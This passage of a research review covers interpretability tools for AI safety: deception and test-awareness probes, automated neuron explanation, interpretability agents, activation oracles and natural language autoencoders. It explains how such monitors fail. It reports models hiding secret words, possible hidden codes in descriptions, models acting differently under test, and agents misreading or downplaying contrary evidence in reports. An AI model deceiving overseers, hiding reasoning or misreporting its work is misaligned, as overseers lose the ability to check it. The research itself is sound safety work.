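The probe's average AUROC was 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.984 on answers from a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood. It scored only 0.374 on a dataset in which models are pressured to lie about facts they know, so there it usually ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a dishonest one. It also flagged harmless fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to leave out damaging information. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

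Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes with other pairs of instructions, many aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated 16 new datasets, each with a known type of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one on 12 of them. Specialised probes therefore seem to help when people know what kind of deception to expect. When the researchers trained and tested probes on the same dataset, nine out of ten scored at least 0.993. This suggests that the activations contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within a dataset, although some of that information may be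 specific to how the dataset was made.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found an even larger gap in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. A probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on more examples of the same kind. In the largest model, its AUROC fell to 0.147 on answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. This is so far below chance that the probe would work quite well with its scores reversed, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

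The labels are also doubtful. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples contained correct answers, because the model had not followed the instruction to lie. The probe separated these from honest examples just as well as it separated real lies. It had apparently learned to detect that a model has been told to deceive, whether or not the model does so. Natarajan and colleagues observe something similar in their own probes, and interpret it as the probes detecting an intent to deceive. However, a probe that detects only the instruction would give the same result, and it might miss a model that deceives people without being told to.

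More varied training data can solve part of the problem. When Kumar had the largest model answer in styles such as pirate talk or slang, probes trained on plain text dropped to chance. Probes trained on four styles as well as plain text scored an average of 0.983 on four other styles that were not in their training data. This is good evidence that probes can be trained to work across styles, but not that they can detect a new kind of deception.

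### Probes for awareness of being tested

Safety researchers also want to detect when a model is aware of being tested, even if it doesn't mention it. This is difficult because test questions tend to look alike. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate standard benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests, but it also classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after another model had rewritten them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. Rewriting requests in formal academic language without changing their structure had almost no effect.

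Devbunova then trained a probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, which cut false alarms on rewritten requests to 7.2%. It also identified every conversational test prompt, all of which the first probe had missed. But those prompts all came from a single collection of dialogues, which the probe may have learned to recognise. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as a test, even though researchers use both sets to test models. Llama 3.1 8B may not have recognised them as tests either, so it is hard to say whether the probes were wrong.

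Some researchers try to avoid the format problem with carefully matched prompts. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes from 16 pairs that share a task, style and length and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. But matched prompts don't guarantee that a probe will generalise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a marker, which gives researchers something definite to predict. The best of ten probes predicted the marker with a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and its results on two were compatible with chance. Directions computed from contrasting prompts, the approach Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark and would have seemed excellent to a researcher who tested it only there. A direction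 that predicts poorly could still change behaviour when researchers subtract it, but they would have less reason to call it test awareness.

### Concepts that people can't label

Labelled examples can only reveal concepts that somebody has thought to look for. Kim and colleagues accept that an interpretation in human concepts may leave parts of a model unexplained, and TCAV scores don't show when this happens. Each concept's score is calculated separately, and the scores don't add up to a fixed total that would reveal a missing concept. A network could score 0.8 for stripes and rely just as heavily on a pattern nobody has a word for. Concept bottlenecks use a fixed list of concepts, which makes it easier to test whether anything is missing.

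Even a familiar concept such as deception is hard to label in cases that people can't judge. To label an answer as a lie, researchers need to know what is true and what the model believes. Kumar could identify the doubtful labels because the questions were simple and had known answers. Nobody could make the same correction if a model proposed a proof that no mathematician could follow.

Researchers could train a probe on cases they can judge and then use it on cases they can't. The capability objection is that they couldn't check whether it still worked. Natarajan and colleagues needed labelled answers to discover that their probe had ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies, and Devbunova needed prompts of known origin to find the confusion with format. Varied training data made probes more reliable in several of these experiments, and it might also help with more capable models.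 But researchers chose the variations because they already suspected what might mislead the probe.

Kim and colleagues suggest that studying the concepts of a network with superhuman abilities could help people improve their own abilities. TCAV alone could not help with concepts that people lack, because it needs examples of a concept to find its direction.

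## A language model that explains another model's neurons

A helper model can start with part of the target model and propose a concept that fits it, so nobody has to think of the concept beforehand. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried this on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion weights. They used GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately.

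### Explain, simulate and score

The method has three steps.

1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and pick out the excerpts that excite a neuron most. Show them to GPT-4 with the neuron's activation on every token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Give the description to another copy of GPT-4, along with excerpts it has not seen. Without access to the real activations, it predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
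3. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is the correlation between them.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reran OpenAI's procedure with different prompts. It reports that OpenAI used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and showed GPT-4 the top five.

If a is the list of real activations, s the list of simulated ones, and ā and s̄ their averages, the score is

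r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

For example, a text of four tokens might have real activations 0, 0, 8, 2 and simulated activations 0, 2, 8, 2. The averages are 2.5 and 3. The real activations differ from their average by −2.5, −2.5, 5.5 and −0.5, and the simulated ones by −3, −1, 5 and −1. The products of these pairs add up to 7.5 + 2.5 + 27.5 + 0.5 = 38. The squared differences add up to 43 for the real activations and 36 for the simulated ones, so the score is 38 ÷ √(43 × 36), or about 0.97. The simulator wrongly predicted some activity on the second token, but this hardly affects the score because it predicted the large activation correctly. Correlation also ignores scale, so simulated activations of 0, 1, 4, 1 would score 0.97 too.

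Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored far lower. OpenAI reports that descriptions of over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and it considers most of those neurons not very interesting. A later count found about 1,700. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer that OpenAI studied closely. Lee and colleagues got an average of 0.121 for randomly chosen neurons from all layers, though with a weaker simulator.

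Descriptions improved slowly as the explainer model grew, and even GPT-4 did worse than people. The size of the model being explained had a much larger effect. Scores fell steeply as that model grew, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. This weakens the hope that explainers will keep up with the models they explain.

The advantage of a stronger explainer may also depend on how researchers present the data. Lee and colleagues compared OpenAI's format, which lists every token with its activation, with a simpler one that shows the plain text followed by the tokens that activate the neuron most.

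| Explainer | Format | Average score, random neurons | Average score, neurons OpenAI had scored above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Every token with its activation | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain text and a list of active tokens | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4 | Every token with its activation | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4 | Plain text and a list of active tokens | 0.124 | 0.225 |

With the simpler format, GPT-3.5's explanations scored at least as high as GPT-4's. The simulator was also a GPT-3.5 model, which may have favoured descriptions from a related model, but something other than the explainer's ability clearly limited these scores. One likely cause is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description could fit them.

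Bills and colleagues therefore also searched for directions in the activations that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to match the simulated activations better, and repeated. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average in the layer where neurons averaged 0.147. However, the search selects directions that GPT-4 can describe, and the model being studied may make little use of some of them.

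### High scores for wrong descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and found that even these descriptions were often wrong. To show how a wrong description can score so well, the paper gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has a description that covers both "2000" and "2001", so the description is wrong about half of what it covers. OpenAI's score uses ten excerpts, five that excite the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the score can reveal the mistake only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, and the description would almost always get a perfect score.

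To catch such mistakes, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the examples that fit the description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fit the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week stayed inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, but responded to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, higher scores from OpenAI's method were not associated with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). All of them had scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a strong relationship.

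The second test measured the neurons' causal effect on the model's output. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues found no task where replacing a single neuron's value had this kind of effect. They then replaced the values of groups of neurons that GPT-4 had most confidently linked to a concept. These groups worked about as well as random ones, except on numbers. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons responded to the right words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

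Defenders of the method have two good replies. First, OpenAI claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, so a description could be right about the strong responses and still do badly on their test. Second, the problem in the causal test may lie more with single neurons than with their descriptions, and Huang and colleagues themselves doubt that neurons are the right unit to study. But neither reply explains why GPT-4's choice of neurons did so much worse than a simple measurement.

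Bills and colleagues also had a causal test of their own, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's predictions move. The score is

1 − (change with simulated activations) ÷ (change with the neuron's average activation).

If the changes are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. Because the score is a ratio, a neuron with changes of 0.0002 and 0.001 would also get 0.8, although it barely affects the model. A good score on this test therefore doesn't rule out the failures that Huang and colleagues found. The test required a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

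Many of the descriptions are also vague. Over 30% of OpenAI's contain the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", which leaves unclear whether words that start with "un" count. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a programming language instead. This makes clear what a description covers, though someone still has to test whether it is true.

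### Labels for SAE features

Researchers now mostly apply the method to SAE features, which tend to have simpler meanings than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) confirms in a large-scale analysis that SAE features are much easier to interpret. It also proposes ways of scoring descriptions that need less compute, including one based on how changing a feature affects the model's output.

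EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, treats a description as a classifier that should pick out the texts where a feature is active. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, because it covers many texts where the feature is inactive. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it misses "won't stop". Scoring the two errors separately addresses much of the criticism of OpenAI's score, provided the test includes near misses such as "stop" after "please".

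Researchers can also train helpers to produce explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, to teach models to describe their features, predict the effect of changes to their activations and identify the words that led to a decision. A model explained itself better than another model did, even when the other model was more capable. Some trained helpers take activations directly as input instead of text descriptions of them.

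### Agents that run their own experiments

AI agents can now test a description by trying new inputs, as a person can. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four descriptions. It then writes a new text to test each description, checks how strongly the feature responds, and accepts, rejects or revises the description. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a similar loop, with separate agents for finding features and explaining them.

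One feature in a small language model had the automatic label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that the feature didn't respond to either, and narrowed the label to "can't". Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels on features from twelve layers across three models. SAGE's descriptions were much better for writing new text that activated the feature, with an average score of 0.59 against 0.30. They were only slightly better for predicting activations on held-out text, at 0.71 against 0.64. The second result is probably the better guide, because SAGE already writes text to activate the feature while working out its description.

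Giving the explaining model more freedom to experiment doesn't always help. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for studying six circuits that people had already analysed. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component, and a second model compared its descriptions with the published ones. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for one answer, did about as well.

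The comparison itself was unreliable. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but it attended most to that word in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts, so an agent could lose marks for a correct description. Claude could also recite the published circuit for the "Mary and John" task from memory, including which components did what. It never mentioned this while it worked, and its answers mostly avoided the original terminology. When Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the experimental results with noise, Claude's accuracy dropped sharply, so it did use the evidence. Smaller amounts of noise made little difference, perhaps because it could rely on memory instead.

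Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a check that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used this to score how well an agent had grouped the heads, from −1 to 1. On the five tasks they tested, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The check is hard to pass from memory alone, but it tests only the grouping, so an agent could sort every head correctly and still misdescribe what the heads do.

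Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave ten agents the opposite task. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, the agents had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each agent tried each concept three times.

| Measure | Best agent | Feature chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the concept from similar or unrelated text | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
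| Adding the concept to the model's output by steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Overall, including how strongly the feature responds | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

The poor steering scores are less serious than they look, because the agents could measure activations during their search but could not try steering, and some of the expert features came from a public list of features for steering. The agents' mistakes in reading their own measurements are more worrying. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese and English, measured a response of 3.81 to the Portuguese and 4.50 to the English, and submitted the feature anyway. Steering with it produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this response as negligible in its report.

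The same agents were also sometimes careful. For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 tested a promising feature on "copycat killer" and rejected it because it responded even more strongly to that phrase than to sentences about cats. Agents built on more capable models generally did better, and these scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with a general index of AI capability. Future agents will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for people to notice.

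### Who checks the helper?

A helper as capable as its target may be just as hard to check, and a second helper used to check the first would need checking too. The same problem arises for auditing agents, which search a whole model for hidden flaws.

Whether helpers need to match their targets is an open question. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a 2023 forum discussion of OpenAI's experiment, one commenter argued that a more capable mind uses more sophisticated algorithms, so it takes more intelligence to analyse. Another replied that a larger model has more parts, but each part need not be more complicated. Suppose every neuron performs a simple operation on two neurons in the layer below. A neuron in layer 32 can depend on 2³² inputs (over four billion), so it looks very complicated on its own, but it is easy to explain to someone who already understands layer 31.

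This is a good argument for building explanations layer by layer, but it doesn't help OpenAI's method, which describes every neuron from the original text alone. That may be one reason scores fell in later layers. Understanding each step also may not be enough to understand the whole, just as someone can follow every line of a proof without seeing why it works.

When researchers use the explain, simulate and score method, they don't have to trust the model that writes a description, because they can compare the activations predicted from the description with the recorded ones. They still have to trust the simulator and the choice of test texts. An agent that designs its own experiments also chooses many of the texts, so researchers who read only its final report are trusting it with much more. They should at least keep the raw measurements, which would have exposed both mistakes that Tan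 and colleagues describe.

Testing descriptions on held-out text catches those that only summarise the examples the helper saw. But random text rarely contains the near misses that would expose a wrong description, as the example of "2000" and "2001" shows, so someone has to think of them. A helper that misunderstands a feature may also fail to think of the inputs that would reveal its mistake. The problem may be worse if the same model writes the descriptions and simulates the neurons, since both copies could share a misunderstanding or even a private code. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the higher-scoring ones. This gives some reassurance about simple neurons, whose descriptions people can judge for themselves.

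Causal checks, such as strengthening a supposed Portuguese feature to see whether the model writes Portuguese, can show that an explanation matches a feature's activations only by coincidence. They don't reveal roles that nobody has tested for, and they take more work than checking activations.

Researchers can also test helpers on problems with known answers. One system that Atkinson and Feucht discuss recovered 88% of the correct descriptions for artificial text detectors, but only about 67% with heavy noise or a restricted set of texts. Human judges rated descriptions of artificial neurons by MAIA, an agent for image models, slightly better than those written by people. These tests measure a helper's actual error rate, but only for concepts that a person could build into the test. A helper that recognises the test could also behave well only while being tested.

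The remaining safeguard is to use a weaker helper that people have more reason to trust, perhaps because it is less able to mislead them. A capable model could write the descriptions while the weaker one simulates and scores them. If the weaker model can predict new activations from a description, the description contains useful information even if the capable model can't be trusted. EleutherAI found that less capable models can produce reliable scores for SAE features, and GPT-3.5 performed comparably to GPT-4 when Lee and colleagues simplified the format. This arrangement therefore seems workable for features that people can already understand.

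This approach is much less promising for concepts that the weaker model lacks. A poor score could then come from either a bad description or a simulator that couldn't understand a good one, and researchers would have no easy way to tell which. OpenAI acknowledges that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't understand or have words for. Choosing a helper is harder still because models have an advantage in explaining themselves, so the most accurate helper may be the model that researchers are unsure about.

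## Language models trained to put activations into words

OpenAI's method and its successors describe a neuron or feature by the texts that activate it. A helper language model can also take an activation directly as input. Language models normally start by converting each token into a list of numbers. An activation is also a list of numbers, so researchers can insert one from the target model among the helper's token lists and train the helper to explain it.

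Two systems put activations into words. An activation oracle answers questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question, and then a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both usually start as copies of the target model.

### Activation oracles

Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, a task in which a language model answers open-ended questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built on it in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Earlier systems had learned to answer narrow kinds of question, such as what a model believes about its user, and they wanted a system that could answer questions very unlike those it was trained on.

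The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens (in practice, question marks) and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations at each placeholder. If h is the oracle's own activation there and v is the target's, the new activation is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

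where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20). Their lengths are 5 and 20, so h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). If v were (0, 2), h′ would be the same. The oracle therefore receives the direction of an activation but not its size, and can work with activations from different layers without further adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with v, but the activations at the placeholders then grew during training, in one setup by a factor of 100,000.

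The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) | 64,000 | Describe the chatbot's tone, personality or restrictions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no to questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Text prediction | 600,000 | Write the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from |

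Text prediction needs no hand-labelled examples, because the text itself supplies the right answer. All the training activations come from the original target model. The main tests, however, use versions of the target with a secret added by fine-tuning, which the oracle never trains on.

In the Taboo test, each of 20 fine-tuned models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never states it. The researchers tell the model to reveal the word, record its activations and ask the oracle what the word is. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, a model receives an extra instruction in a simple code and follows it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. A black-box method did better than both by starting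 a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and letting the model finish it. Other models act on an assumption about the user's gender but deny having one, and the oracle named the gender correctly 97% of the time.

These scores depend on choices that would be hard to make in a real audit, because an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't measure which choice works better. For example, an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts scored 4.4% on Taboo when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received a single well-chosen activation.

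Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between the activations of two models, one of which had learned to give harmful advice on medicine, investments or extreme sports. The prompt only asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An auditing agent that read the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the topic of the fine-tuning. An existing method that needs more tuning did equally well. Higher scores may not have been possible, because most of these models hardly misbehaved outside their topic.

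More varied training data made the oracles better. The oracle trained on all three tasks did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Karvonen and colleagues separated variety from quantity by training two oracles on 400,000 examples each, one with text prediction and one without. The one with text prediction did better on most measures, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. However, each tested model had a single deliberate change, unlike the many simultaneous changes that ordinary training makes.

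### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by training two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from these passages alone. It is a copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from, with a final adjustment learned in training.

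If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's estimate, both models learn to reduce

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations and many descriptions of them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns the average. If this error is 0.90 and the NLA's error is 0.27, the FVE is 1 − 0.27 ÷ 0.90 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of what the verbalizer writes is true, because the formula compares activations and never looks at the text.

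Training begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at a random point and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the target's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude never sees the activations, so its summaries are informed guesses about what the target is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

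The verbalizer then improves by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In the version for publicly available models, each round has three steps.

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor produces an estimate from each description. The smaller the squared error, the higher the reward.
3. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write the descriptions that earned the most, and the reconstructor learns to bring its estimates closer to the real activation.

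If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write text like the first and less likely to write text like the third, regardless of their content.

### What keeps the text readable, and what would make it true

L does not measure the wording or meaning of a description, so gibberish earns the same reward as a clear sentence if the reconstructor can decode both equally well. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers gradually began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

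The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from departing from that style, but neither rewards it for being right. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start.

Readable text could also contain a hidden code (steganography). For example, the order of the passages might carry information that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the descriptions and remeasuring the FVE. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow over training. Rewriting them to be more coherent or cutting them to two or three sentences caused large drops, but these changes also remove information.

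This is good evidence against codes that depend on order or exact wording, but a code that depends on meaning could survive all of these changes. For example, if a verbalizer's text had come to include Korean history whenever the target's activations represented the input as a likely test, a French translation would still include it.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is correct. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents.

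Later experiments support the distinction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and tested them throughout training. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the target might be using on a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction.

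### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers can test a description by editing it and seeing whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. Claude then wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

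The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original estimate from the edited one, and added the difference to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the new line with "mouse" or "house". The change worked in about half the attempts, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

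So the description captured something that influences the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", and adding the difference may simply have made Claude more likely to write that word. Replacing Claude's entire activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect, possibly because the plan matters most at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

Another experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". Claude saw a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked it for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

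They take this as evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added difference might work like a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the experiment would show that the information affects Claude's choice, but not that Claude already had a belief about it. The behaviour is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trouble reproducing it through the public version of the model.

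### Confabulation and confidence

NLA descriptions often contain confabulated details about the text that the target is reading. The description of a passage about Korean historical records had the general theme right but included a false reference to a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes.

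The reconstructor can help slightly in telling true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as the FVE rose.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a judge, another language model that rewarded claims the text supported and penalised claims the text contradicted. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. A judge of this kind can check claims about the text, but not whether the target is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested. Greater accuracy about the text might also make false claims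 about the target's reasoning more convincing.

Activation oracles confabulate too, and the question can suggest what to make up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a response on bypassing electronic locks. It gave a made-up explanation involving memorable brand names. Simple changes to a question's wording moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

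People who have tried oracles on other safety tasks report similar problems. They say many answers are too vague to be wrong, or fit the general theme but name the wrong subject. When they asked an oracle to predict the answer to a sum, it kept giving the same few numbers regardless of the sum.

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle will usually answer even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five measures of confidence in an oracle's answers, using four oracles and the secret-word task. A well-calibrated measure gives 70% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time. For answers in free text, the best-calibrated measure was how often twenty answers to the same question agreed. If the auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the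 oracle score each one directly works better. Either approach should help identify random guesses, but agreement is misleading if an oracle makes the same mistake every time.

### Blind spots for particular concepts

Oracles can learn a consistent mistake from their training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained oracles on these models' activations. An oracle trained on the model that hides "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf", although this training might be expected to make it a specialist in that word.

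| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Exact secret word recovered | Secret word or a close clue recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures come from models that give hints about the word. With models that had learned to refuse such requests, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

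A probe could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations even when the oracle failed to name it, so the information had not been lost. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in a group of middle layers made it more likely to name the word. The failure was also specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but could still find "moon".

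A plausible explanation is that the secret affects the activations throughout training but is never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. If so, an oracle could learn to ignore any persistent property of a model, including one that an auditor would want to find. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model would avoid the problem if that version doesn't already have the property. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five simple words, so it isn't clear how common this failure is. An NLA that started as a copy of a model with a hidden objective still helped agents find that objective, so starting from a suspect model doesn't always cause the failure.

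### Reading an activation or guessing

A verbalizer or oracle is a full language model, so it can make inferences that the target model didn't. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives the example of a target that represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion. An oracle might infer the conclusion from those clues and report that the target had represented it. A linear probe is less likely to do this because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

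An oracle can also recover the target's input text from the activations and answer from that. The simplest check is to give another model only the text and ask it the same question. For some tasks, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions of activations provided nothing beyond what the helper could get from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect a language model given the full text to do well on all the tests they used to track their NLAs' progress. Those tests can show that an NLA is improving, but not that it reveals anything beyond the text.

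Researchers can remove this shortcut by keeping the answer out of the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, shuffling nationalities, foods and hobbies so that they couldn't be guessed from a name. They gave the model only a name, such as "Ahmed Hassan", and asked the oracle for a detail such as that person's favourite food. For the publicly available models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all three training tasks. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was about 35%.

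The oracles must have got some of this information from the activations, since it was in neither the prompt nor their training data. The low scores may partly reflect how the target models stored the facts. These fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

Another approach is to keep the words the same and change the target model's state. For example, the target can write "That means we only need to" while solving either a complete problem or one with a missing number. If the target's state reflects the missing number, an oracle that reads that state might distinguish the two cases. When users tried this, the oracle almost always gave the same answer for both.

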